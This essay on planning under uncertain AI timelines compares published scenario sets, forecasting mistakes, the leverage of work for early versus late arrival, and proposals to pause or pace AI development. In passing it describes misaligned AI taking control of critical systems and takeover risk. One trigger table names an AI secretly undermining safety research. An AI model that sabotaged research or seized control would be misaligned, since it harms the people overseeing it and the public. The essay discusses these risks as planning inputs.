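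*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the resulting five stories year by year, with alternative endings. In "The Plateau", the ending depends on whether one enormous training run in 2027 succeeds. If it disappoints, investors leave and AI becomes a cheap, ordinary tool. If it works, a rival soon releases a comparable open-weight model, hackers strip out its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. A reader can easily turn a branch like this into a joint estimate by judging how likely the run is to work and how likely each later step is if it does.

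None of the nine questions concerns the date or speed of takeoff. The longer list included a jump from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, but the researchers dropped it from the core because it would mostly affect the chance of misalignment. In Carla and Dan's table, takeover is two and a half to three times as likely after a fast takeoff, which would be a reason to keep it. Instead, each story sets both the date and the speed. AI research is fully automated by about 2028 in the fastest story, while "The Plateau" stops in 2029 with no sign of superintelligence. Readers can compare an early, fast takeoff with a future where progress stalls, but they can't see a fast takeoff in 2040.

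The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues covers a much wider range of dates, but by sorting experts' views into types instead of telling stories:

| Type of view | AGI arrives | Takeoff | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present methods are enough | Late 2020s to early 2030s | AI research speeds it up | Probably rapid |
| Targeted new methods are needed | Mid-2030s to 2040s | Gradual | Uncertain |
| Deep learning has fundamental limits | 2050s or later | Too early to ask | Not specified |
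| The economy changes slowly | Possibly soon | May happen inside laboratories with little outside effect | Slow, with transformation in the 2040s or later |

This is a good summary of which beliefs tend to go together, and it makes their dependence explicit. But Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hold mixed views, and point out that even *AI 2027* may be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching AGI soon doesn't imply a sudden jump afterwards. Someone who adopts a whole row will miss combinations that mix rows, such as a missing method found in 2045, followed by a fast takeoff.

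### Published sets that fix the date

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, all set in 2030, and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties. The original 2023 set used five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The Office cut these to 13, and experts then voted for the final five.

A fixed year makes the scenarios easy to compare. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. Separate scores distinguish how good AI is from how well people cope with it, which isn't possible in stories that combine everything.

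The drawback of combining the estimates is that, in these scenarios, more capable AI always arrives earlier. In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and misaligned systems gain significant control over critical systems. Readers can't tell how much of the danger comes from the AI's capability and how much from its arrival three years after the scenario was written. The scenarios also generally assume that greater capability leads to more adoption, though the authors accept that one could increase without the other.

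Short notes on the outlook to 2040 partly fix this. In the notes on Slow Burn, the authors suggest that institutions could be caught off guard if a breakthrough followed years of slow progress. This is the late, fast path from Carla and Dan's table, but the authors give it a paragraph rather than a story.

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) also fix the year. In their scenarios, progress by 2030 has stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated, and superintelligence is a variant of the last. They point out that the same trajectories could happen on other timescales. For example, AI might improve rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. Some of the experts they consulted expected slow progress until 2030 but human-level AI in later decades. A set of scenarios that stops in 2030 can't include that view, and it would also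 omit the half of Dan's probability and the third of his risk that he puts after 2035.

None of the four sets includes probabilities, so readers who want a total have to make the scenarios mutually exclusive and then supply their own. The Government Office for Science expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%. It is better to ask which scenario 2030 will resemble most, with "none of them" as a sixth answer, because only one answer can then be correct.

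### Using the median as the plan

Dan's median date for the SAR is the end of 2035. If he planned only for the middle band, he would estimate the risk at 18%, so close to the correct 17% that he couldn't spot his mistake from the total. But he would have no plan for a SAR before 2029, which he considers 20% likely and which accounts for 35% of his risk. A document that plans for only one date is a sign of this mistake.

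### Mixing milestones

Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, was about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus questions must be ones that somebody can settle, so the site's test for AGI is easier to pass than many definitions. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. These forecasts are for different events, so their average, 2040, isn't a forecast of either one.

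Confusing the SAR with superintelligence can cause a larger error. Carla gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, but only a 36% chance of one followed by a fast takeoff. If half of those takeoffs finished before 2029, her chance of superintelligence by then would be 18%. Quoting her 60% as the chance of superintelligence would more than triple it.

This error usually shows up when a scenario starts a step on the date its source gave for an earlier one. The error can change what people decide to do. In RAND exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

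### Mixing conditional and unconditional forecasts

Suppose Carla's 24% assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If there is a 40% chance of a slowdown, and a slowdown would cut the risk to 8%, the unconditional risk is 0.6 × 24% + 0.4 × 8%, or about 18%. A colleague who mistook the 18% for a no-slowdown figure and repeated the adjustment would get about 14%.

People can make the same mistake with whole scenarios. The British scenarios deliberately leave out any response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. An official who quoted the harms in Take-Off as the expected result would be treating a conditional scenario as a forecast.

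Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a particular investment plan or diplomatic agreement. A minister who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening can't tell whether a particular policy would change that chance.

### Moving the date but freezing the world

If a writer moves the SAR from 2028 to 2040 but keeps the probabilities for 2028, the risk stays at 30% instead of falling to 11.6%. The scenario will usually also have the same leading companies, the same lead over China and hardly any more robots than in 2028. The opposite mistake is to lower the risk just because time has passed.

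AI has also advanced since the scenarios were written. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their stalled scenario, the best AI in mid-2030 has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours on coding tasks. According to the Government Office for Science, METR's figure had already reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month their OECD paper came out. The paper's figure for slower progress is two days. METR's November figure of 27 hours exceeds that if a day means eight working hours. If a day means 24 hours, METR's figure will pass two days in early 2027 at the current pace.

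This comparison is rough. AI could still stall, but it would stall at a higher level than the paper describes, so anyone using a published scenario should check its starting point before debating its outcome.

### Finding a detailed story too probable

Details make a story easier to imagine, and people tend to mistake that ease for evidence that the story will happen. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Each added detail can only lower the story's probability or leave it unchanged, because one more thing has to be true.

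Carla gives a 14.4% chance to an early SAR, a fast takeoff and then a takeover. The race ending of *AI 2027* follows that path and adds many details, including a Chinese rival two months behind, a close committee vote and a treaty negotiated by AIs. If it added only six details, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance of that exact story would be 14.4% × 0.8⁶, or 3.8%. The other 10.6 percentage points cover stories with the same outcome but different details.

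One way to catch the error is to ask people for the probability of the outcome alone before they read the story, then for the probability of the whole story afterwards. If the second probability is higher, the details have misled them.

People make the reverse mistake when they reject an outcome because one detail turned out wrong. In *AI 2027*, China consolidates its AI companies by mid-2026. It did not do so, so that exact story can no longer happen. But Carla's 14.4% estimate should hardly change, unless she thought a takeover was likely because of the consolidation.

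## Choosing what to do while the date is uncertain

The likeliest date for superintelligence isn't necessarily the one to plan for. The value of preparing for a timeline is its probability times the leverage there, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if that timeline turns out to be true. Dan gives a 20% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028. Suppose that $1 million spent on that case would cut the risk of takeover six times as much as $1 million spent on a later one:

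| SAR arrives | Probability | Leverage | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 |
| After 2028 | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |

Dan should spend his first million on the early case, although he thinks it is only a quarter as likely as the later one. But leverage usually falls as more money is spent. If a second million spent on the early case had a leverage of only 3, it would be worth 0.6, and he should spend it on the later case instead. He can therefore split his money sensibly without deciding which date is right.

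### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, questions a common assumption among people who work on AI safety, that short timelines have more leverage. It compares three worlds, in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

If superintelligence arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very likely builds it first, takeoff is fast, and few governments or industries have adopted much AI. Safety funders are rich but can't spend most of their money in time. If superintelligence arrives in 2035, China may be ahead, and society has had a decade to get used to AI. With a 2045 arrival, the US and China are about equally likely to lead, and takeoff is probably slower, so people may be able to use a lot of human-level AI labour before superintelligence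 arrives.

Taylor and MacAskill separate two ways of doing good:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

value of other improvements = improvement in that future × chance of avoiding takeover

The first formula matters because preventing an AI takeover achieves less if a dictator would have ruined the future anyway. To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill each gave four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps going well. The table gives Taylor's figure first.

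| What has to go well | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a pandemic or great-power war | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| They avoid locking in bad ideas or failing to bargain with others | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
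| Value of the future (1 is the best possible) | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.043 |

(The note gives Taylor's value for 2045 as 0.14, but her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.)

Both authors rate 2035 highest. In 2027, a fast takeoff makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and by 2045 authoritarian governments are more likely to have a decisive advantage. Preventing a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than preventing one in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 54% more on MacAskill's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world should therefore work on the 2027 world only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points.

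The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that China becomes much stronger. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of a decisive advantage in 2027 and a 50% chance in 2045, and thinks that if China gets that advantage, extreme concentration of power is about 50% likely. If China's chance stayed at 10% and America's rose to make up the difference, her value for 2045 would rise from 0.16 to 0.19, close to her value for 2027. It might rise further, because China's influence also lowers some of the later rows.

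The other assumption is that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. A reader who thinks an ordinary, decent future is almost as good can ignore the last two probabilities. If that reader multiplies only the first two, 2035 is at most 10% better than either of the other dates, so leverage depends almost entirely on how much risk one can remove. Taylor and MacAskill say they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day, and that the main point is to count the value of the future at all.

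They give no figures for takeover risk. They think it is probably lower if superintelligence arrives later, because safety research will have had more time and money, and because a slower takeoff lets people use weaker, trusted AIs to monitor stronger ones. Their main doubt is that current AI may be unusually safe, because it learns from human writing and so already understands human values well. Later methods might lack this advantage.

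Lower takeover risk makes other improvements more valuable, since they only matter if people keep control. The size of this effect depends on how high the risk is. With the invented risks from the joint example, 30% for a SAR by 2028 and 11.6% for one after 2035, the chance of avoiding takeover rises from 70% to 88%, so other improvements are about a quarter more valuable on the later timeline. If the risks were 80% and 40%, they would be three times as valuable.

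Forethought advises people with the right knowledge who can start on takeover risk today to concentrate on shorter timelines. It advises funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035, when more projects will be able to absorb large sums and there may be AI researchers to hire. People working on other problems, such as preventing coups, are advised to plan tentatively for timelines longer than ten years.

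### The case for concentrating on early arrival

A strong argument for working on short timelines is that they are more neglected. If AI research is automated in 2027, the people working on safety now will have done most of the work, whereas by 2035 governments and large charities may have joined in. Taylor and MacAskill report that effective altruism, the movement that provides much of AI safety's funding, has grown by 10–25% a year. At 25%, it would be six times as large after eight years. If an extra researcher's contribution falls in proportion to the number already working, a researcher contributes six times as much today as in 2035. At 10% growth, they contribute about twice as much.

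The same growth is also a reason to wait, because a funder's investments and a researcher's students multiply too. If a donor's money and the field both grow sixfold, the donor neither gains nor loses by waiting. A researcher can't save this year's work for 2035, so the field's current neglect is a stronger reason to act now for a researcher than for a donor.

A higher risk of takeover on short timelines makes work on those timelines more valuable only if people can reduce the risk. If superintelligence arriving in 2027 meant a 95% chance of takeover whatever anyone did, preparing for later arrival dates would do more good.

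An early arrival is also easier to plan for. Toby Ord points out that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, America will probably have the same president, and the main companies and technologies will be much the same. A plan for 2028 can therefore name the officials who would have to sign an order and the companies that would have to obey it, while a plan for 2035 can't. The main technologies could also be different by then, since large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote.

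These arguments seem to justify giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone warrants, but they don't justify ignoring everything after 2028, especially for people whose main resource is money.

### Planning over the whole distribution

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that most people should have a wide distribution over arrival dates rather than short or long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and many are very unsure themselves. In the spring, Kokotajlo gave AI as good as top experts at nearly everything a 28% chance of arriving in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would have had about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

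Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to use uncertainty as an excuse to plan for the most convenient date. A mayor told that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as though it won't. The second is to wait for the experts to agree. They probably won't agree until events are already under way, and by then only crude responses will be left.

He wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, because people will be least prepared then. He is less sure about people who already work on AI risk. They may have moved from hedging to betting on an early date, and he thinks they underrate work that needs five years or more to produce results.

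Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years from planning to having much influence. He gave a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. His record also shows what long projects can achieve. In 2009, he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined.

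The discount is much larger for someone who expects a SAR sooner. Carla gives a 60% chance of a SAR by the end of 2028, so for her a book begun now would keep at most 40% of its value, and less after counting the chance of a SAR from 2029 to 2031. To be worth writing, it would have to be at least two and a half times as good as her best quick project. Ord thinks gaps like this between someone's best and second-best options are fairly common, so some people with Carla's dates should still write the book, though far fewer than with Ord's.

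### Sorting actions by when they pay off

Few actions are useless outside one range of dates, but many are worth much more in one than in another.

| Mostly if arrival is early | Mostly if arrival is late | At nearly any date |
|---|---|---|
| Writing detailed plans that use safety methods available now | Founding a research field or an organisation | Securing AI companies against theft |
| Building relationships with the people who now run the leading companies | Supporting candidates for junior offices, who may reach senior ones later | Safety research by people who can start today |
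| Investing in today's leading AI companies to fund safety work | Building a community of AI safety researchers in China | Giving governments staff who understand AI and the power to inspect it |
| Drafting emergency orders for the current government | Outreach to school and university students | Deciding in advance what evidence would justify stopping |

Most of the first two columns comes from Ord or from Taylor and MacAskill. The third column is the obvious place to start, because those actions are worthwhile whatever the date. Security work done in 2027 would need updating by 2040, but a company that has kept thieves out for years would find that easier than one starting from nothing. Taylor and MacAskill similarly argue that urgent safety research trains people who can move to other problems if AI takes longer.

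There isn't room for everyone in the third column, though, and one person rarely needs to cover all three. A graduate student might sensibly finish a PhD while an experienced researcher drops other work to focus on next year's models. The mix across the whole field matters most, so Ord addresses funders and career advisers as well as individuals.

### Pausing and pacing

Companies and governments can also change when superintelligence arrives. In autumn 2026, several people close to the leading companies argued for delaying it, though they differed widely on how long the delay should be.

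Paul Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could defeat a later slowdown. According to Constantin, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. He admitted that few people share his view but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at those two companies agreed on one.

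The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. *AI 2040: Plan A* is the Project's story of how a joint slowdown might work. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that it deliberately assumes the government does what the Project recommends. Writing a plan as a story can reveal steps that don't work, but it isn't evidence that governments would adopt the plan.

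In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development but not pausing it. He calls stopping infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, and limits on speed. One such limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version.

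Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Amodei's aim probably requires the international agreement that his essay barely discusses. This is their main disagreement. A domestic slowdown might be enough if researchers were a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, but Lifland doesn't think they are.

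The Project has estimated how much delay several measures would cause. The estimate for the computing cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Putting off one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | 2 weeks to the SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
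| 60–90-day waiting period from January 2027 | 2 months to the SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI |
| Capping capabilities research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The figures come from a model whose predicted dates have moved by years, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact delays. The last row is at least plausible. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. If labour and chips have equal weight in the Cobb-Douglas formula, cutting that share to 15% halves the pace of software progress, which would turn a one-year wait into two. But Larsen and Dean think the extra year would most likely not prevent a takeover, and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

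The 60–90-day waiting period delays TED-AI by 1.5 to 3 months more than it delays the SAR, giving researchers more time to study the SAR before TED-AI arrives. A pause that ends before the SAR exists doesn't add this time. For safety work that can't start without the SAR, a short waiting period could be more useful than a longer pause in 2027.

Whether America can slow down without falling behind depends on what its lead consists of. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack argues that its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not a few months of research. If American companies cut capabilities research from 64% of their computing power to 15% while Chinese companies stayed at 64%, America would still devote about twice as much computing power to that research as China. But if America's computing power were split equally among three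 companies and China pooled its own, each American company would have 30% less for capabilities research than the Chinese project. Parrack discusses this objection, along with the possibility that export controls fail.

A single company could also pause first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving defends a pause in which one leading company stops its capabilities research, moves the staff to safety and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The option to resume limits what the company can lose. But the company has to judge whether its rivals are really pausing, and Irving acknowledges that companies seldom act on such ambiguous evidence.

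### Whether it is too early to pause

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, according to Patel. His doubts about a software intelligence explosion already weaken the case for urgency, since he thinks a pause in 2027 would probably interrupt AI that wasn't about to cause one. The tagline of Patel's episode is that people still won't understand what is at stake if a pause happens now. If a government pauses before voters see the danger, those voters may want to end the pause just as the danger appears.

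Patel raised a related objection in September, when Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause. In Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026), Patel replied that pausing then would increase the risk of takeover, and asked, "Pause to do what?" He would support a pause to make sure the AIs about to start an intelligence explosion were well monitored, reliably aligned and able to align their successors.

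Christiano's proposal answers Patel's question, since companies can improve their security without waiting for better AI. It also gives a reason to doubt that a later pause will still be possible. Suppose a government can sustain only one pause, and that pausing once the SAR exists would do three times as much good as pausing now. Waiting is better only if there is more than a one in three chance that the later pause will be possible. Theft, a race with China or an intelligence explosion that nobody outside the company notices could each prevent the later pause.

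The case for an early pause is strongest if companies use it for work that they can do now and will need later, such as security. It is weaker for alignment research that depends on seeing the SAR. A short pause with a stated purpose would be a sensible compromise, because it would preserve the public's patience for a longer pause later and establish a working method for it.

### Chips that accumulate during a pause

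The most technical objection to a pause, made by Patel and others, is that computing capacity would keep growing while research stopped, so takeoff would be faster afterwards.

To test it, suppose that in January 2027 the SAR is a year of work away, and takeoff would then last ten months. A pause stops all capabilities research for two years. Before the SAR, extra chips help only with experiments, so four times as many chips double the pace. After it, they also provide more researchers, so four times as many chips quadruple the pace. For simplicity, assume the number of chips changes only during the pause.

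| Chips when research resumes | SAR arrives | Takeoff | Superintelligence arrives | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January 2028 | 10 months | November 2028 | None |
| Same number as before | January 2030 | 10 months | November 2030 | 24 months |
| 1.4 times as many | November 2029 | 7 months | June 2030 | 19 months |
| 4 times as many | July 2029 | 2.5 months | September 2029 | 10.5 months |

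The objection is partly right. If chips double every year, a two-year pause delays superintelligence by less than one year and cuts takeoff to a quarter of its length. People get more time before the SAR but much less time with it. The pause is therefore worthwhile if they need the time to secure companies or negotiate a treaty, but not if they need it for research on the SAR itself.

But chips might not accumulate so fast. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) opposes a pause on the grounds that investors would leave and an AI winter would follow, with progress coming only from slow improvements in chips. If so, companies would have little reason to keep buying chips. It is therefore hard to argue both that a pause would end the investment boom and that it would leave an enormous stockpile of chips.

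wolajacy's deeper fear is that humanity would never build superintelligence, which the post considers worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Katja Grace answers this kind of worry in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). If superintelligence is so valuable, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. She seems right about forever, though investors could still stay away for longer than a government had planned.

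A government can also limit the share of chips that companies use for research after the pause. If the number of chips has quadrupled by then, cutting the share used for capabilities research from 64% to 15% would leave that research with slightly less computing power than it had before the pause. Takeoff would then last about as long as it would have without a pause. The limit would be hard to maintain because any company could speed up greatly by breaking it, so inspectors would need to be in place before research resumed. The accumulated chips are therefore a stronger reason to plan how a pause ends than to avoid starting one.

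### Evidence that should change the plan

People change their plans when the evidence changes. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that drastically faster progress since about the summer had helped convince him to slow down. The same month, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano put the risk of losing control at 4% over the next year. Ten weeks later he said it was closer to 10%.

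It is better to decide in advance what evidence would count, because a company under commercial pressure can always find a reason to dismiss the latest warning. A useful trigger is an event that would probably happen on one timeline but probably not on the other. Suppose Dan thinks there is an 80% chance that AI's 50% time horizon will pass a working month by October 2027 if the SAR is coming by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance otherwise.

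| By October 2027 | Dan's chance of a SAR by the end of 2028 | Value of early work | Value of later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Horizon passes a working month | 40% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| It doesn't | 7% | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With the leverage of 6 from the first example, Dan should already put his next million into early arrival. He should watch for a missed threshold, because that would reverse his choice, while passing it would only strengthen it.

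Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to develop AI safely, the ability to judge how dangerous it is, and the ability to restrain its development. If any of these improves or fails, a plan may need to change even if the expected date stays the same.

| What happens | Change of plan |
|---|---|
| Capability indices bend upwards at several companies | Move people from long projects to work that pays off within a year |
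| Progress slows and companies stop adding training compute | Start more long projects and rebuild reserves |
| Leading companies can reliably stop thieves | Save a longer pause for when the SAR exists |
| The US and China agree to inspect each other's data centres | Prepare for years of joint slowdown |
| An AI secretly undermines safety research | Stop using it for research, whatever the forecast says |

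A trigger also has to leave enough time to act. In a six-month takeoff, a company that waited for the SAR before improving its security would probably finish too late. For fast takeoffs, the trigger should therefore be an earlier milestone, such as the Automated Coder, even though this means more false alarms.

People who expect slow change also need triggers. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepted that his view assumes there will be clear warning signs before it is too late. That assumption is safer if someone has named the signs and has enough access to see them.

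### When the crucial year passes quietly

A plan can also fail if the predicted year passes and nothing happens, because people may then dismiss the warnings and everyone who mentioned the date. Ord expects some of this in 2027, since many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction instead of an illustration. He notes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

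The damage can be practical as well. Suppose Carla runs a charity and spends all its money by the end of 2028, because she thinks a SAR is 60% likely by then. By her own estimate, she has a 40% chance of reaching 2029 with no money, tired staff and little credibility. By the earlier calculation, she would still put the takeover risk at almost 16%. Keeping a fifth of the budget in reserve would leave her less to spend before an early SAR, but it would keep the charity running if the SAR came later.

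The forecast year might also pass without a SAR because a slowdown worked, in which case a forecast that assumed no slowdown could still have been right. Critics will probably call the forecast a false alarm anyway. Forecasters can make that charge harder to support by always giving the year together with the forecast's conditions and the chance of a later date, and by publishing in advance what they would conclude if no SAR arrived that year.
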